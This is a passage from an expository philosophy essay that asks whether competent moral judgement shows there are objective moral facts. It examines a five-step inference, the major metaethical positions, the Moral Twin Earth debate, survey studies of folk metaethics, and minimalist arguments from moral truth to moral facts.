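# Does Being Able to Tell Right from Wrong Show That There Are Objective Moral Facts?

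## The question and the steps of the inference

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are, whether anything makes them true, and, if so, how people could know it. One of its questions is how being good at moral judgement differs from knowing what morality is. Suppose a judge reliably tells right from wrong. The judge hears that a guard tortured a prisoner for fun and sees at once that this was wrong. Harder cases take longer, but the judge gets those right too. Somebody then asks the judge whether objective moral facts exist. One might infer that the judge can answer, and that the answer must be yes, because the judge already seems to know one such fact, that the guard acted wrongly.

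Philosophers who agree completely about the guard still disagree about that answer. They reject the inference at different steps, so we need to define a few terms and then lay out the steps.

### Judging an act and judging morality

A first-order moral judgement is a judgement about what is right, wrong, good or bad, such as "Torturing the prisoner was wrong", "People ought to keep promises that have become inconvenient" or "A lenient sentence would be better here than a harsh one". A metaethical claim is about the nature of moral judgements or moral facts, such as "Moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes", "To call an act wrong is to express disapproval of it" or "Nobody can learn a moral truth by observation alone".

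According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, people asking questions of this second sort step back from particular moral debates to examine what all the parties take for granted, and they can mostly do so without taking a side. Whether they can do it without any moral assumptions is doubtful, according to the same entry. People can agree at one level and disagree at the other. Two people who disagree about physician-assisted suicide, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can still share a view of what morality is, while two people who condemn the guard in the same words may not.

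Because of this independence, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare could see no difference between a world with values built into its fabric and one in which those values have vanished but people go on caring about exactly the same things. J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), granted that people's concerns might stay the same, because first-order judgements need not change with the truth of a second-order view, but he thought the worlds still differed. In the world with objective values, something backs up people's concerns, and a person could come to care about the right things simply by finding out how things are, whereas in the other world a new concern is only a change in someone's feelings. The judge could live in either world and say the same about the guard. The question is whether the judge's skill reveals which world it is.

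### Moral facts, objectivity and knowledge

A moral fact is whatever has to be the case for a moral claim to be true. Geoff Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), compares the claim that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Taken at face value, both claims report facts and are true if things are as reported. Some moral facts would be particular, such as the fact that this guard acted wrongly. Others would be general and would not need instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) points out that genocide could be wrong even if nobody ever committed it.

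A fact is objective if no person's or group's attitudes, conventions or endorsement make it a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond. It is an objective fact that the diamond is made of carbon, because everyone could believe otherwise and be mistaken. The diamond is also in fact worth $1000, but this depends on people, since it would be worth less if everyone thought it was.

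To call an act's wrongness objective is to deny only that it comes from somebody's taking a stand against such acts. The wrongness can still depend on states of mind, such as the prisoner's agony and the guard's enjoyment, which any sensible account of why the act was wrong will mention. Universal agreement does not establish objectivity, because people might all value the same thing and their valuing might still be, as Mackie insisted, just something that people do. Objective duties can also differ from person to person. Someone could believe that different castes have different duties because the universe is arranged that way. That opinion would be unattractive, but it would be about objective facts.

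Knowledge is, roughly, justified true belief. A belief is justified when the believer has good enough grounds for it. A jury with strong but misleading evidence may be justified in a false belief, while a lucky guesser has a true belief without justification. Philosophers disagree about whether this analysis is right. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put a hundred questions to 1785 English-speaking philosophers, and about a thousand answered the one on the analysis of knowledge. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 24% for justified true belief, 32% for some other analysis and 31% for the view that knowledge has no analysis. The rough version is enough here because the part that matters most is common ground: nobody can know that the guard acted wrongly unless the guard did act wrongly.

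### The five steps

With these words in place, the tempting thought about the judge becomes a chain of five claims:

1. A judge reliably reaches correct moral verdicts.
2. So the judge knows, say, that this act is wrong.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. So there are objective moral facts.
5. So the judge can come to know this by the same reasoning.

Step 1 describes a track record. Here "correct" means true, although one could also call a judge competent for reaching the verdicts that careful people reach, whether or not those verdicts are true. Step 2 infers a single piece of knowledge from the track record. How much more this inference needs depends on what justification requires. Reliabilists think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so for them the inference needs little more than the track record. About a third of the philosophers who answered the survey's question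 on justification lean toward reliabilism.

Step 3 is a claim about what exists, not about the judge. Step 4 adds one adjective, and much of the dispute among philosophers is about that adjective. Step 5 is about the judge again, and it bears directly on the question the judge was asked at the start. A philosopher observing the judge might work through Steps 1 to 4 on the judge's behalf. Step 5 adds that the judge can reach the same conclusion alone, starting from the wrongness of the act.

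The word "so" in every step after the first marks an inference. A reader can therefore deny a step, or accept it but deny that it follows from the earlier steps. For example, a philosopher who is certain that there are objective moral facts may still think that Step 4 needs its own argument.

### Five views of morality

Error theorists think that moral claims purport to state facts and that there are no such facts. Their view is usually compared to atheism. An atheist takes "God loves you" to be a real assertion about the world but thinks nothing in the world makes it true. Mackie is the standard example of an error theorist, though *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes this. Philosophers also disagree about whether the theory should count moral sentences as false or as neither true nor false.

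Expressivists hold that moral judgements are fundamentally attitudes, such as approval or planning, rather than representations of fact. In A. J. Ayer's early, blunt version, saying that stealing money is wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval. Later expressivists, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, pursued a programme called quasi-realism. They start from attitudes alone and try to justify saying that moral claims are true, known and independent of our attitudes.

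Constructivists hold that there are moral truths, and that what follows from the standpoint of valuing agents determines them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports how Christine Korsgaard, a leading constructivist, contrasts her view with that of her opponents. She thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, while her opponents think the procedures are correct because they track truths that exist independently of the procedures.

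Those opponents are moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are objectively true. On the broader definition in Sayre-McCord's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a realist need only believe that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, so constructivists can also call themselves realists. The narrower definition is more convenient here because Step 4 depends on objectivity.

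Naturalist realists think that objective moral facts are natural facts, which broadly scientific methods can investigate. For example, a utilitarian is a naturalist realist if they think that moral obligation is the same thing as producing happiness, and that this is so whatever anyone's attitude to it. Many naturalists propose nothing so simple, and some decline to describe moral properties in non-moral words at all.

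Non-naturalist realists agree that there are objective moral facts but deny that these are identical with or reducible to natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* uses G. E. Moore's account of goodness in *Principia Ethica* (1903) as its model of the view. On this view, natural science alone could not settle what is good, and in that sense moral philosophy is an independent subject.

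The table gives the first step at which each view rejects a claim or puts a new meaning on it.

| View | First step in dispute | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Error theory | Step 1, rejected | No verdict that an act is wrong is true, so no judge reliably reaches true ones |
| Expressivism, early form | Step 1, rejected | Verdicts express attitudes and are neither true nor false |
| Expressivism, quasi-realist form | Step 1, reinterpreted | The expressivist says "correct", and later "knows" and "fact", but explains these words by way of attitudes |
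| Constructivism | Step 4, rejected or reinterpreted | Moral facts depend on the standpoint of valuing agents; some constructivists call them objective in a different sense |
| Naturalist realism | None up to Step 4; Step 5 open | Objective moral facts exist, but finding out that they do may take more than good verdicts |
| Non-naturalist realism | None up to Step 4; Step 5 open | As above, with the added task of explaining how anyone learns of facts that are not natural |

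Some entries depend on how one reads the steps. An error theorist who takes competence to mean agreement with careful people can accept Step 1 and will then stop at Step 2. (Some philosophers make the Moorean argument, which runs in the opposite direction, from the certainty that torture is wrong to the falsity of error theory.) When constructivists speak of objective truths, they usually mean truths independent of anyone's actual judgements. These truths would still depend on what rational agents would agree to under suitable conditions, so they would not satisfy Step 4 as defined here.

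Realism alone is also not enough to get anyone past Step 2. It is a view about what exists, so a realist can consistently be a sceptic who thinks that no moral belief is ever justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism even finds a tension between wanting moral facts to be objective and wanting guaranteed access to them, because everybody could be wrong about objective facts. Constructivists have less difficulty here, because facts that depend on people can still be known, as the price of the diamond can.

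All five views have living defenders. Of the 1024 philosophers who answered the relevant question in the PhilPapers survey, 32% accepted or leaned towards naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. Respondents could pick more than one answer, and 18% chose something else. The two kinds of realist together form the largest group, but they disagree about what sort of fact a person recognises when telling right from wrong.

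### What follows and what the judge could learn

A conclusion follows from a premise if the premise cannot be true without the conclusion also being true. It is easy to confuse whether a conclusion follows from a premise with whether a person could learn the conclusion by reasoning from that premise.

When a conclusion follows from premises, the premises often justify it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who counts 25 people in a room and infers that there are fewer than 100. The conclusion follows, and the count justifies it. In another of the article's examples, a father at the zoo sees a striped animal and says it is a zebra. His son asks how he knows it is not a cleverly disguised mule. The father replies that it is a zebra, and that a zebra is not a disguised mule. His argument is valid,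 but it seems to give the boy no reason to accept the conclusion. A disguised mule would have looked just the same, and the father apparently had to rule it out before he could trust his eyes. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning can ever justify its conclusion.

The judge starts from the wrongness of the guard's act and concludes that there is at least one moral fact. This inference raises both questions. Could the act be wrong without there being such a fact? And does a judge who had no opinion about moral facts beforehand gain a reason to believe in them this way, or did the judge have to take them for granted to trust the verdict?

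Someone might also be able to answer one of the two questions but not the other for a reason that involves no circularity. Many philosophers hold that water is necessarily H2O, so a glass can't contain one without the other. Yet people could tell when a glass was full of water for thousands of years before modern chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on non-naturalism describes realists who think that moral words work in a similar way, so that a person can use "good" competently without knowing what goodness is. If they are right, the judge could know that the guard acted wrongly, and wrongness could be an objective property, but the judge might have no way to discover that it is objective by thinking about the guard.

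## What a competent moral judge has to know

According to Step 1, the judge has a track record, and Step 2 is the inference that the judge therefore knows the guard acted wrongly. Whether this follows depends on what the judge has a record of doing, because people call a judge competent for two different achievements, and only one of them involves truth.

### Competence with and without truth

On the success reading, competent judges reliably reach true verdicts. On the neutral reading, they reliably reach the same verdicts as careful people, whether or not any of those verdicts are true. "Careful" has to be neutral as well, because if it meant tending to get moral questions right, the two readings would be the same. It can mean finding out what happened, applying the same standard to friends and strangers, and thinking before answering.

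An atheist who has studied Jewish dietary law for thirty years can look at a menu and say which dishes the law forbids. She knows, for example, that it forbids cheeseburgers, which is a fact about a legal tradition and the people who keep it. Her observant friends also believe that God forbids cheeseburgers. She can predict that verdict just as well, but she thinks it is false because she does not believe in God. So in her own view, she is competent about the law on the success reading, but about God's will only on the neutral reading.

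Error theorists can be in the same position with morality. They may be excellent at picking out the acts that careful people condemn, and may feel the same revulsion at them, while thinking that no act has the property of being wrong. The scholar can say "according to the law" to show that she is reporting the law without endorsing it, whereas people normally just say that the guard acted wrongly. But she could also leave that phrase out. At the counter with a friend, she would probably say "You can't have that one", and nobody could tell from the sentence that she was an atheist.

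On the success reading, Step 2 follows from Step 1 with few further assumptions. The judge's belief that the guard acted wrongly is true and came from a reliable process, so a reliabilist would count it as knowledge. But on this reading, Step 1 already assumes that there are moral truths. Someone who doubts that has no reason to accept Step 1, so the inference cannot persuade them.

On the neutral reading, everybody, including the error theorist, can accept Step 1. But Step 2 no longer follows, because knowledge requires truth and a verdict can match what careful people think without being true. The inference looks most persuasive to someone who accepts Step 1 on the neutral reading and then infers Step 2 on the success reading. This mistake is easy to make because we can directly observe that a judge agrees with careful people, but not that the verdicts are true. To get from agreement to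 truth, we would need a further argument, perhaps that careful people agree because they are all responding to the same moral facts.

Even the success reading implies only that some verdicts are true, not what makes them true, so a constructivist can accept it as easily as a realist can. To reach Step 4, the judge would also have to know that wrongness is objective. Some philosophers think that anyone who understands the word "wrong" already knows, or at least tacitly assumes, something like this.

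### What moral words might teach their users

Mackie thought that the ordinary meaning of moral words includes a claim to objectivity. He imagined somebody wondering whether it would be wrong to take part in research on bacteriological warfare. This person could ask whether they want to do the work, or how they will feel about it in ten years, but according to Mackie they want to know whether the work would be wrong in itself. David Brink is a realist, so he disagrees with Mackie about whether such questions have answers, but he has a similar view of where people start. He writes that "we begin as (tacit) cognitivists and realists about ethics" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism). A cognitivist thinks that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false.

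If Mackie is right about meaning, a judge who is competent on the success reading can infer Step 4 from two things the judge knows: that the guard acted wrongly, and, from understanding the word, that whatever is wrong is objectively wrong. But the second piece of knowledge is conditional. It concerns what an act would have to be like to be wrong, and Mackie accepted it while denying that any act is like that. Understanding a claim to objectivity is therefore never enough to know an objective fact. The scholar of dietary law, likewise, can know what would have to be the case for God to forbid cheeseburgers without knowing whether it is the case.

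Michael Smith has worked out in more detail what people learn when they learn moral words, as have Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. On their view, a competent speaker has mastered many platitudes, commonplaces that anyone who understands the words is disposed to accept. Some connect moral judgement with action, such as that people who think an act is right are normally inclined to do it. Others concern what morality is about, such as that right acts often contribute to human flourishing. Still others are more formal, such as that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way.

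Jackson and Pettit call their version moral functionalism. Very roughly, the method is to write down all the platitudes, replace every moral word with a blank, and look for the properties that best fill the blanks. Wrongness is then whatever property it is that cruel acts usually have, that people tend to avoid when they recognise it, that others may blame them for, and so on. Speakers don't need to be able to recite the list. They know it in the way native speakers know grammar, who hear at once that a sentence is wrong but may not know which rule it breaks.

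If objectivity is on the list, competent judges tacitly know something metaethical. Smith includes a platitude that he connects with objectivity: when one person says an act is right and another says it isn't, at most one of them is correct. This is weaker than the objectivity that Step 4 requires. A constructivist can accept it too, because rational agents might all have to agree on a single answer, and their agreement might be what makes it the answer. Smith's own theory explains rightness in terms of what people would want if they were fully rational. His platitude is at best a sign of absolutism, the view that the truth of a moral claim is not relative to any person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism distinguishes absolutism from objectivism and suggests that people may often confuse the two.

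Other habits of competent speakers point away from realism. People seem unwilling to defer to experts when they form moral views, and they do not expect everybody to accept their reasons. The same entry mentions both habits as possible evidence that common sense also contains an anti-realist intuition. It also expresses doubt that ordinary people have a determinate opinion about a distinction this fine.

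Moral talk could also commit speakers to something they are unable to notice. *Might moral epistemologists be asking the wrong questions?* argues for this using the sentence "You have to give Bill a hundred dollars", which can state a moral obligation, a legal obligation or prudent advice, depending on the context. According to the linguist Angelika Kratzer, the context supplies a ranking of possible situations, and the sentence is true if you pay Bill in all the top-ranked ones. Someone who uses the sentence morally is also committed to that ranking being the moral standard, and for realists this commitment is the metaphysically significant part.

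The paper argues that people presuppose this part rather than assert it. Someone who says "It wasn't Bill who danced" takes for granted that somebody danced. People also readily infer "You must save the drowning child" from "You may not let the drowning child drown". If the premise only denied that some moral standard permits letting the child drown, it would be true even if there were no moral standard, and the conclusion would not follow. The conclusion does follow if both sentences take a moral standard for granted.

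Anybody who understands the sentence about Bill can see what it presupposes. But the moral presupposition concerns a ranking that linguists posited to explain how modal verbs work, so we should not expect ordinary speakers to detect it. A judge could therefore use moral words perfectly and still be unable to discover, by thinking about what they mean, that every verdict commits her to there being a moral standard. Nor would this commitment amount to knowledge, since a person can take for granted that somebody danced when nobody did.

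### Wrongness and water

Brink and Richard Boyd, another naturalist realist, deny that competent speakers need theoretical knowledge of what moral words refer to. Horgan and Timmons (1996) reconstruct their view in order to attack it in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. Earlier naturalists had tried to define moral words in non-moral terms, for example "good" as "pleasant". Moore objected that a competent speaker can always ask, without confusion, whether something pleasant is good. Boyd and Brink can grant him the point about definitions. Water is H2O even though "water" doesn't mean "H2O", and a competent speaker ignorant of chemistry could sensibly have asked whether water was H2O.

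Boyd explains how a word can refer to something whose nature its users do not know. Roughly, a term refers to a kind of thing if causal connections between that kind and people's use of the term tend to bring what they say with it closer to the truth about that kind over time. These connections typically include fairly accurate ways of recognising easy cases, roughly true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. A medieval cook had all three for water. She could tell it from vinegar, had learned that it puts out fires, and could ask someone else about a well she didn't trust.

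On this view a judge who says that the guard acted wrongly may be picking out a natural property as surely as the cook did. Brink suggests which sort of property it might be. He thinks that moral properties are functional, which means that a thing has them because of the causal role it plays, and that the relevant role concerns the survival, needs and flourishing of human beings. Whether he is right is a question for theory, and the judge could condemn the guard correctly for a lifetime without considering it. (How naturalists think we come to know moral facts is a separate matter.)

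On Boyd's account, a word refers to moral wrongness only if its users apply it roughly accurately, at least in easy cases. For Step 1, this implies that a community with a word for moral wrongness must already have some competence on the success reading. But this is a philosopher's conclusion about the community, and its members do not learn it by being accurate, just as the cook did not learn a theory of reference by recognising water.

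The comparison with water is weakest where Boyd mentions experts. Someone who can't tell gold from pyrite will leave the question to an assayer, but few people would let a professor of ethics decide whether they may leave their husband. Boyd says only that the connections that fix a word's reference typically include deference to experts, so a moral word could refer without such deference. Still, people's reluctance to defer suggests that they use "wrong" rather differently from "gold".

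### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons based their best-known objection on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which its inhabitants also call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ. Most people who consider the case think that the inhabitants' word refers to XYZ while ours refers to H2O, although both groups use the word in nearly the same way. A causal theory of reference explains this well, because XYZ regulates their use of the word and H2O regulates ours.

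Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, sets out the moral version. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" as we do. They apply the words to actions, people and institutions, they normally act on their judgements, and they treat what is "good" as especially important in deciding what to do. Let us suppose that on Earth people call options good when these maximise overall happiness. On Moral Twin Earth people call options good when they could will everyone to act in the same way, as Kant's categorical imperative demands. The objection then runs as follows:

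1. On the causal theory, "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of it.
2. A property to do with happiness regulates the use of "good" on Earth, and a property to do with universal law regulates its use on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So on the causal theory the two words refer to different properties.
4. But suppose that an Earthling calls killing one innocent person to save many "good", and a twin calls it "not good". Intuitively, the twin is denying of the act exactly what the Earthling affirms.
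5. So the two words do not refer to different properties, and the causal theory is false of moral words.

Horgan and Timmons also explain why accepting the third claim and ignoring the intuition would not help the realist. If Jones says that the president is a crook and Smith says that the president is not, both can be right if they are talking about the presidents of different countries. A realist who said the same of the Earthling and the twin would become a relativist. Horgan and Timmons call this sort of relativism chauvinistic because it ties the meaning of a word too tightly to how one group happens to use it.

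If the objection succeeds, competent moral speakers understand something about "good" that has no counterpart for "water". They recognise the word's practical role, so they can tell that they disagree with the twins without investigating what regulates anybody's use of it. Freiman, in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, lists moral functionalism among the theories that the thought experiment threatens, even though some of the platitudes describe this role, which seems to count in their favour. The threat arises because two communities could agree on the practical platitudes but differ so much about which acts are good that different properties would best fill the blanks.

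Recognising a disagreement also does not show that someone knows an objective fact. Väyrynen notes that philosophers dispute whether people who genuinely disagree must be talking about the same property. An expressivist can accept that the Earthling and the twin disagree, and explain this by saying that one approves of the killing and the other disapproves.

Väyrynen replies on Boyd's behalf that critics who raise this objection have neglected part of Boyd's theory. For "good" to refer to moral goodness, its users must be able to improve their beliefs about moral goodness by further reasoning, unless bias or something similar gets in the way. Suppose people on both planets keep reasoning without bias. If their uses of "good" converge, the most likely explanation is that both words referred to one property all along and the two communities had rival theories of it. Boyd thinks some of our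 own past disputes, such as the one about slavery, were like this. In that case, the causal theory fits the intuition, and the objection fails.

If the two communities never converge, at most one is approaching the truth about moral goodness, and something must explain why the other is not. Perhaps "good" plays a different practical role there after all, or its people began with too many false beliefs, or they reason by unreliable methods. Väyrynen argues that on any of these explanations, it is no longer clear that the two communities' words refer to the same property. The objection relied on this being clear, so it fails here too.

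Not everyone will share this last judgement. If the twins deliberate and blame as we do, many people may still think we disagree with them, even if no amount of reasoning would bring us to agree. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, have defended the intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk them. The debate now covers thoughts as well as words. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* uses a related case, about a single person's normative concepts, to argue against causal theories of what thoughts are about. Väyrynen leaves open whether Boyd's condition on reference is plausible.

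Which side is right matters little for the judge. If Boyd and Väyrynen are right, what "good" refers to depends partly on where a whole community's reasoning would lead if it continued without bias. Someone could be excellent at judging everyday cases without knowing this.

### What people believe about morality

If moral competence brought metaethical knowledge, people who judge easy cases well should agree about whether morality is objective, at least when asked in the right way. Psychologists have been asking people this for about twenty years. They have not usually tested whether their participants were good moral judges, but most participants agree about robbery and racial discrimination, which is enough for some competence on the neutral reading.

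In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about ethics, facts, social conventions and matters of taste. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and marked it as true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then picked five statements, two of them ethical, on which each student had a firm view, and told the student that an earlier participant had disagreed. Students could reply, among other options, that the other person was surely mistaken or that possibly neither of them was. Goodwin and Darley used the two sets of answers to compute a score from 1 (least objective) to 3 (most objective). Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical ones 2.56, conventions 2.00 and taste 1.34.

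The answers behind this average varied a great deal. Nearly all the students agreed that conscious racial discrimination was wrong, with a mean of 5.86 on a six-point scale, but only 54% marked the statement as true, and the rest called it an opinion. For the statement about opening fire on a crowd, 68% chose "true". Most students also agreed, less strongly, that abortion was permissible in the circumstances described, yet just 2% called this true. Only 13 of the 50 put all the ethical statements in the same category. In a second experiment with 76 people, Goodwin and Darley asked whether there could be a correct answer about whether each statement was true. 83% said yes for the wrongness of robbing a bank, and 17% for the permissibility of assisted death. Many researchers concluded from such results that ordinary people are metaethical pluralists, meaning that they are objectivists about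 some moral issues but not others.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, thought that earlier studies had made people look more realist than they were. If two members of one culture disagree about an act, a cultural relativist will also say that one of them is mistaken, because that person has misjudged what the culture's standards imply. Pölzler and Wright taught their participants the difference between moral and metaethical claims, tested whether they had understood it, and offered them several kinds of realism and anti-realism to choose from. Some tasks concerned morality in general, such as choosing whether moral facts were more like discoveries, divine commandments, inventions or illusions. Others concerned particular claims, such as that Martin Luther King was a righteous man. Participants who said that only one party to a disagreement was right then considered a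 second case, in which the parties came from different cultures.

Pölzler and Wright recruited 172 people online and at an American college, and kept 117 for analysis. These participants gave anti-realist answers 77% of the time in the general tasks and 89% in the particular ones. Half were consistently anti-realist across both, and nobody was consistently realist. The most popular views were that moral truth depends on one's culture and that it depends on the individual. When Pölzler and Wright rescored their own disagreement tasks in the older way, the share of realist answers rose from 13% to 35% in the general tasks and from 11% to 40% in the particular ones. So the older studies may well have counted many relativists as realists.

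The new design also has weaknesses, several of which Pölzler and Wright discuss. They left out about a third of the people they surveyed, included no extreme cases such as murder or rape, and offered more anti-realist options than realist ones in most tasks. When participants chose between six theories, two of them realist, 32% chose a realist one, close to the 33% expected from random choice. But random choice does not explain all the results, because it would have produced fewer people with consistently anti-realist answers than Pölzler and Wright found, and far more realist answers in some of the other tasks.

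A more radical criticism is that most participants in such studies do not answer the question the researchers meant to ask. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) re-examined the written explanations Goodwin and Darley's students gave for why the other person disagreed with them. Goodwin and Darley had set aside 7 of the 102 explanations because the student did not think the disagreement was genuine. Bush and Moss recoded 100 of them and found that only about 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes. Another 44% attributed it to something else, such as the other person imagining a robbery in desperate circumstances.

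Some people also seem to hear "Could you both be correct?" as a question about how much anyone knows. In an earlier American study that Bush and Moss discuss, 45% of participants said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct. They probably meant that either person might be right, for all we can tell, since it is hard to believe that so many people are relativists about what Caesar drank.

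Asking directly about objectivity works no better. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective. One of the two coders thought three of the answers expressed roughly what philosophers mean, and the other thought none did. About 40% of the participants described something closer to the opposite, that different people have different moral views. Pölzler and Wright's training might reduce such misunderstandings, but Bush and Moss point out that it may reveal what people would think after a short course in philosophy rather than what they thought before.

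Pölzler and Wright quote a related realist reply from Brink, who insists that his appeal to common sense was about what moral thought and practice presuppose, not "a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". People can be bad at describing their own presuppositions. Pölzler and Wright answer that realists have offered little evidence of what those presuppositions are, and that the first attempts to measure less reflective intuitions also suggest that most people lean towards anti-realism.

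Answers about objectivity may also serve a social purpose. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of how people see objectivists and relativists. Participants thought relativists more tolerant and empathic and preferred their company, but thought objectivists more serious about morality. When asked to answer in the way that would most impress somebody who agreed or disagreed with them, participants changed their metaethical stance accordingly. But in the last study, only telling participants that such a person would evaluate them did not change their answers. So people can use metaethics to make an impression, but there is little evidence so far that they do so when they fill in a questionnaire.

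Brain research may eventually explain why moral judgements can feel like reports of fact. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* describes similarities between how people make moral and perceptual choices, and suggests that these similarities might contribute to the feeling. The researchers propose that later studies test this idea by measuring people's views about moral objectivity. A judge who had the feeling would still have to find out whether it was accurate.

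### Disagreement among competent people

The experiments make it very hard to believe that moral competence gives people an explicit grasp of the question of moral objectivity, though they do not establish what most people think about it. Students almost unanimously judged racial discrimination wrong but divided nearly evenly over whether its wrongness was a truth or an opinion, and hardly anybody in Bush and Moss's sample could say what "objective" meant.

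Professional philosophers understand the question of whether there are objective moral facts, and they still disagree about it. In the PhilPapers survey, realists were the largest group, but they were split between naturalists and non-naturalists, and none of the five views attracted more than about a third of respondents. Many of these views contradict each other, so a good number of philosophers must be mistaken. If moral competence were enough for metaethical knowledge, all the mistaken philosophers would be incompetent moral judges. Defending that conclusion would require evidence, other than their metaethics, that expressivists or error theorists are worse than realists at telling right from wrong.

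It would be more plausible to say that the mistaken philosophers tacitly know the right answer but deny it when they theorise, as a native speaker may follow a rule of grammar and then misstate it. The disagreement among philosophers doesn't rule this out. But tacit knowledge would be little use to a judge who is asked whether objective moral facts exist. The judge would have to make it explicit through argument, and philosophers disagree about the arguments.

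None of this proves that the inference from Step 1 to Step 5 is unsound. People can do arithmetic correctly all their lives without learning that there are infinitely many prime numbers, though the proof uses only simple facts about multiplication and division. If most of them guessed that there were finitely many, their guess would have no bearing on whether the proof is sound. Similarly, an argument from the wrongness of torture to objective moral facts could be good even if few competent judges had ever thought of it.

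The philosophers' disagreement is harder to dismiss, because many of them have examined arguments of this kind and rejected them. This gives us some reason to doubt that the inference is as simple as it looks. But the critics object to different steps, so we cannot tell from their disagreement which step is wrong, or whether any is.

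## From a true moral sentence to a moral fact

If the judge knows that the guard acted wrongly, then the guard did act wrongly. That is all Step 3 takes from Step 2. The judge's skill makes no further difference, and someone with a terrible record who happened to condemn the guard could argue in the same way. Applied to torture in general, the argument has four lines:

- A. Torture is wrong.
- B. So the sentence "Torture is wrong" is true.
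- C. So it is a fact that torture is wrong.
- D. So there are moral facts.

Almost everyone accepts line A, but philosophers have disputed line D for centuries. Either they overlooked a very short proof, or "There are moral facts" is a weaker claim in this argument than in their disputes.

### How minimalism licenses each line

Minimalists about truth think that calling a claim true adds nothing of substance to asserting it. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, and Blackburn (1996) relies on it in a reply to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. According to Blackburn, people make no theoretical progress by moving from "Slavery is bad" to "It is true that slavery is bad", or by adding that this is really true and corresponds to the world.

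In *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, Golub lists the main claims of the theory, which is also called deflationism. It holds that sentences of a single pattern, such as "'Torture is wrong' is true if and only if torture is wrong", give the whole meaning of "true". The word is still useful because it lets people endorse claims without repeating them, as in "Everything the witness said is true."

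That pattern takes us from line A to line B. Minimalists treat "It is a fact that" in the same way. For them, saying "It is a fact that torture is wrong" only repeats the verdict on torture, so line C follows. Line D generalises from line C, since the fact that torture is wrong is about what is wrong, and so there is at least one moral fact.

In line D, "moral fact" should cover only facts that something is wrong, right, good, bad or the like. Error theorists think that nothing is wrong, so they think that torture is not wrong. By the same rules, they could derive that it is a fact that torture is not wrong. If this were a moral fact, their view that nothing is wrong would commit them to moral facts.

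Not every utterance can go into line A. Golub describes a version of minimalism on which a sentence can be true or false if it is declarative and there are sufficient standards for when people may assert it. "Torture is wrong" qualifies because it is declarative and people expect reasons for it, but "Torture!!" said in a tone of disapproval does not. Ayer held a view of truth very like minimalism, but he could still deny that moral sentences are true because he thought they only look like assertions.

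Line B also relies on the sentence "'Torture is wrong' is true if and only if torture is wrong." Someone who says this has not taken a side on torture, so the words "torture is wrong" cannot be expressing disapproval there. "If lying is wrong, so is breaking promises" raises the same difficulty, which philosophers call the Frege–Geach problem. In Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue*, a realist objects that "if hooray" and "if boo" make no sense. The quasi-realist replies that people use conditionals to examine whether their attitudes fit together. The conditional about lying, for example, can be used to tell a politician who refuses to lie but happily breaks promises that his attitudes do not fit together. The quasi-realist adds that football fans can say "If Tottenham sucks then Everton is even worse" without believing in a mysterious property of sucking.

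Gibbard (2009), in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, gives a more systematic answer. He treats normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what people ought to do, think or feel, as restrictions on combinations of plans and ordinary beliefs. Someone who accepts "Either it's not yet noon or I must leave now" rules out thinking that noon has come while rejecting the plan of leaving, but hasn't yet decided to leave. These restrictions can be negated and joined with "or", so a sentence about what someone must do can go wherever a sentence about the weather can. On this account, calling a normative belief true or false is agreeing or disagreeing with it.

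So expressivists need an account of complex moral sentences before they can use minimalism to make the derivation. In 1996, Blackburn thought it was too early to say whether his own account would succeed.

### Eleven and the existence of numbers

A similar argument seems to prove that numbers exist. Only 1 and 11 divide 11, so 11 is a prime between 8 and 12. Therefore there is a prime between 8 and 12, and since every prime is a number, there are numbers. The arithmetic is easy to check, but philosophers of mathematics still disagree about whether numbers exist. Platonists think numbers are objects that exist outside space and time, and nominalists think there are no such objects.

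Few of these philosophers would say that the ten-year-old has settled the matter. Hartry Field, a nominalist, rejects the premise taken literally. He thinks "11 is a prime between 8 and 12" is true according to a story, in roughly the way that "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is, though the story of arithmetic is extremely useful. Other philosophers accept both the premise and the conclusion, but doubt that "There are numbers", when inferred from simple arithmetic, answers the question that divides platonists and nominalists.

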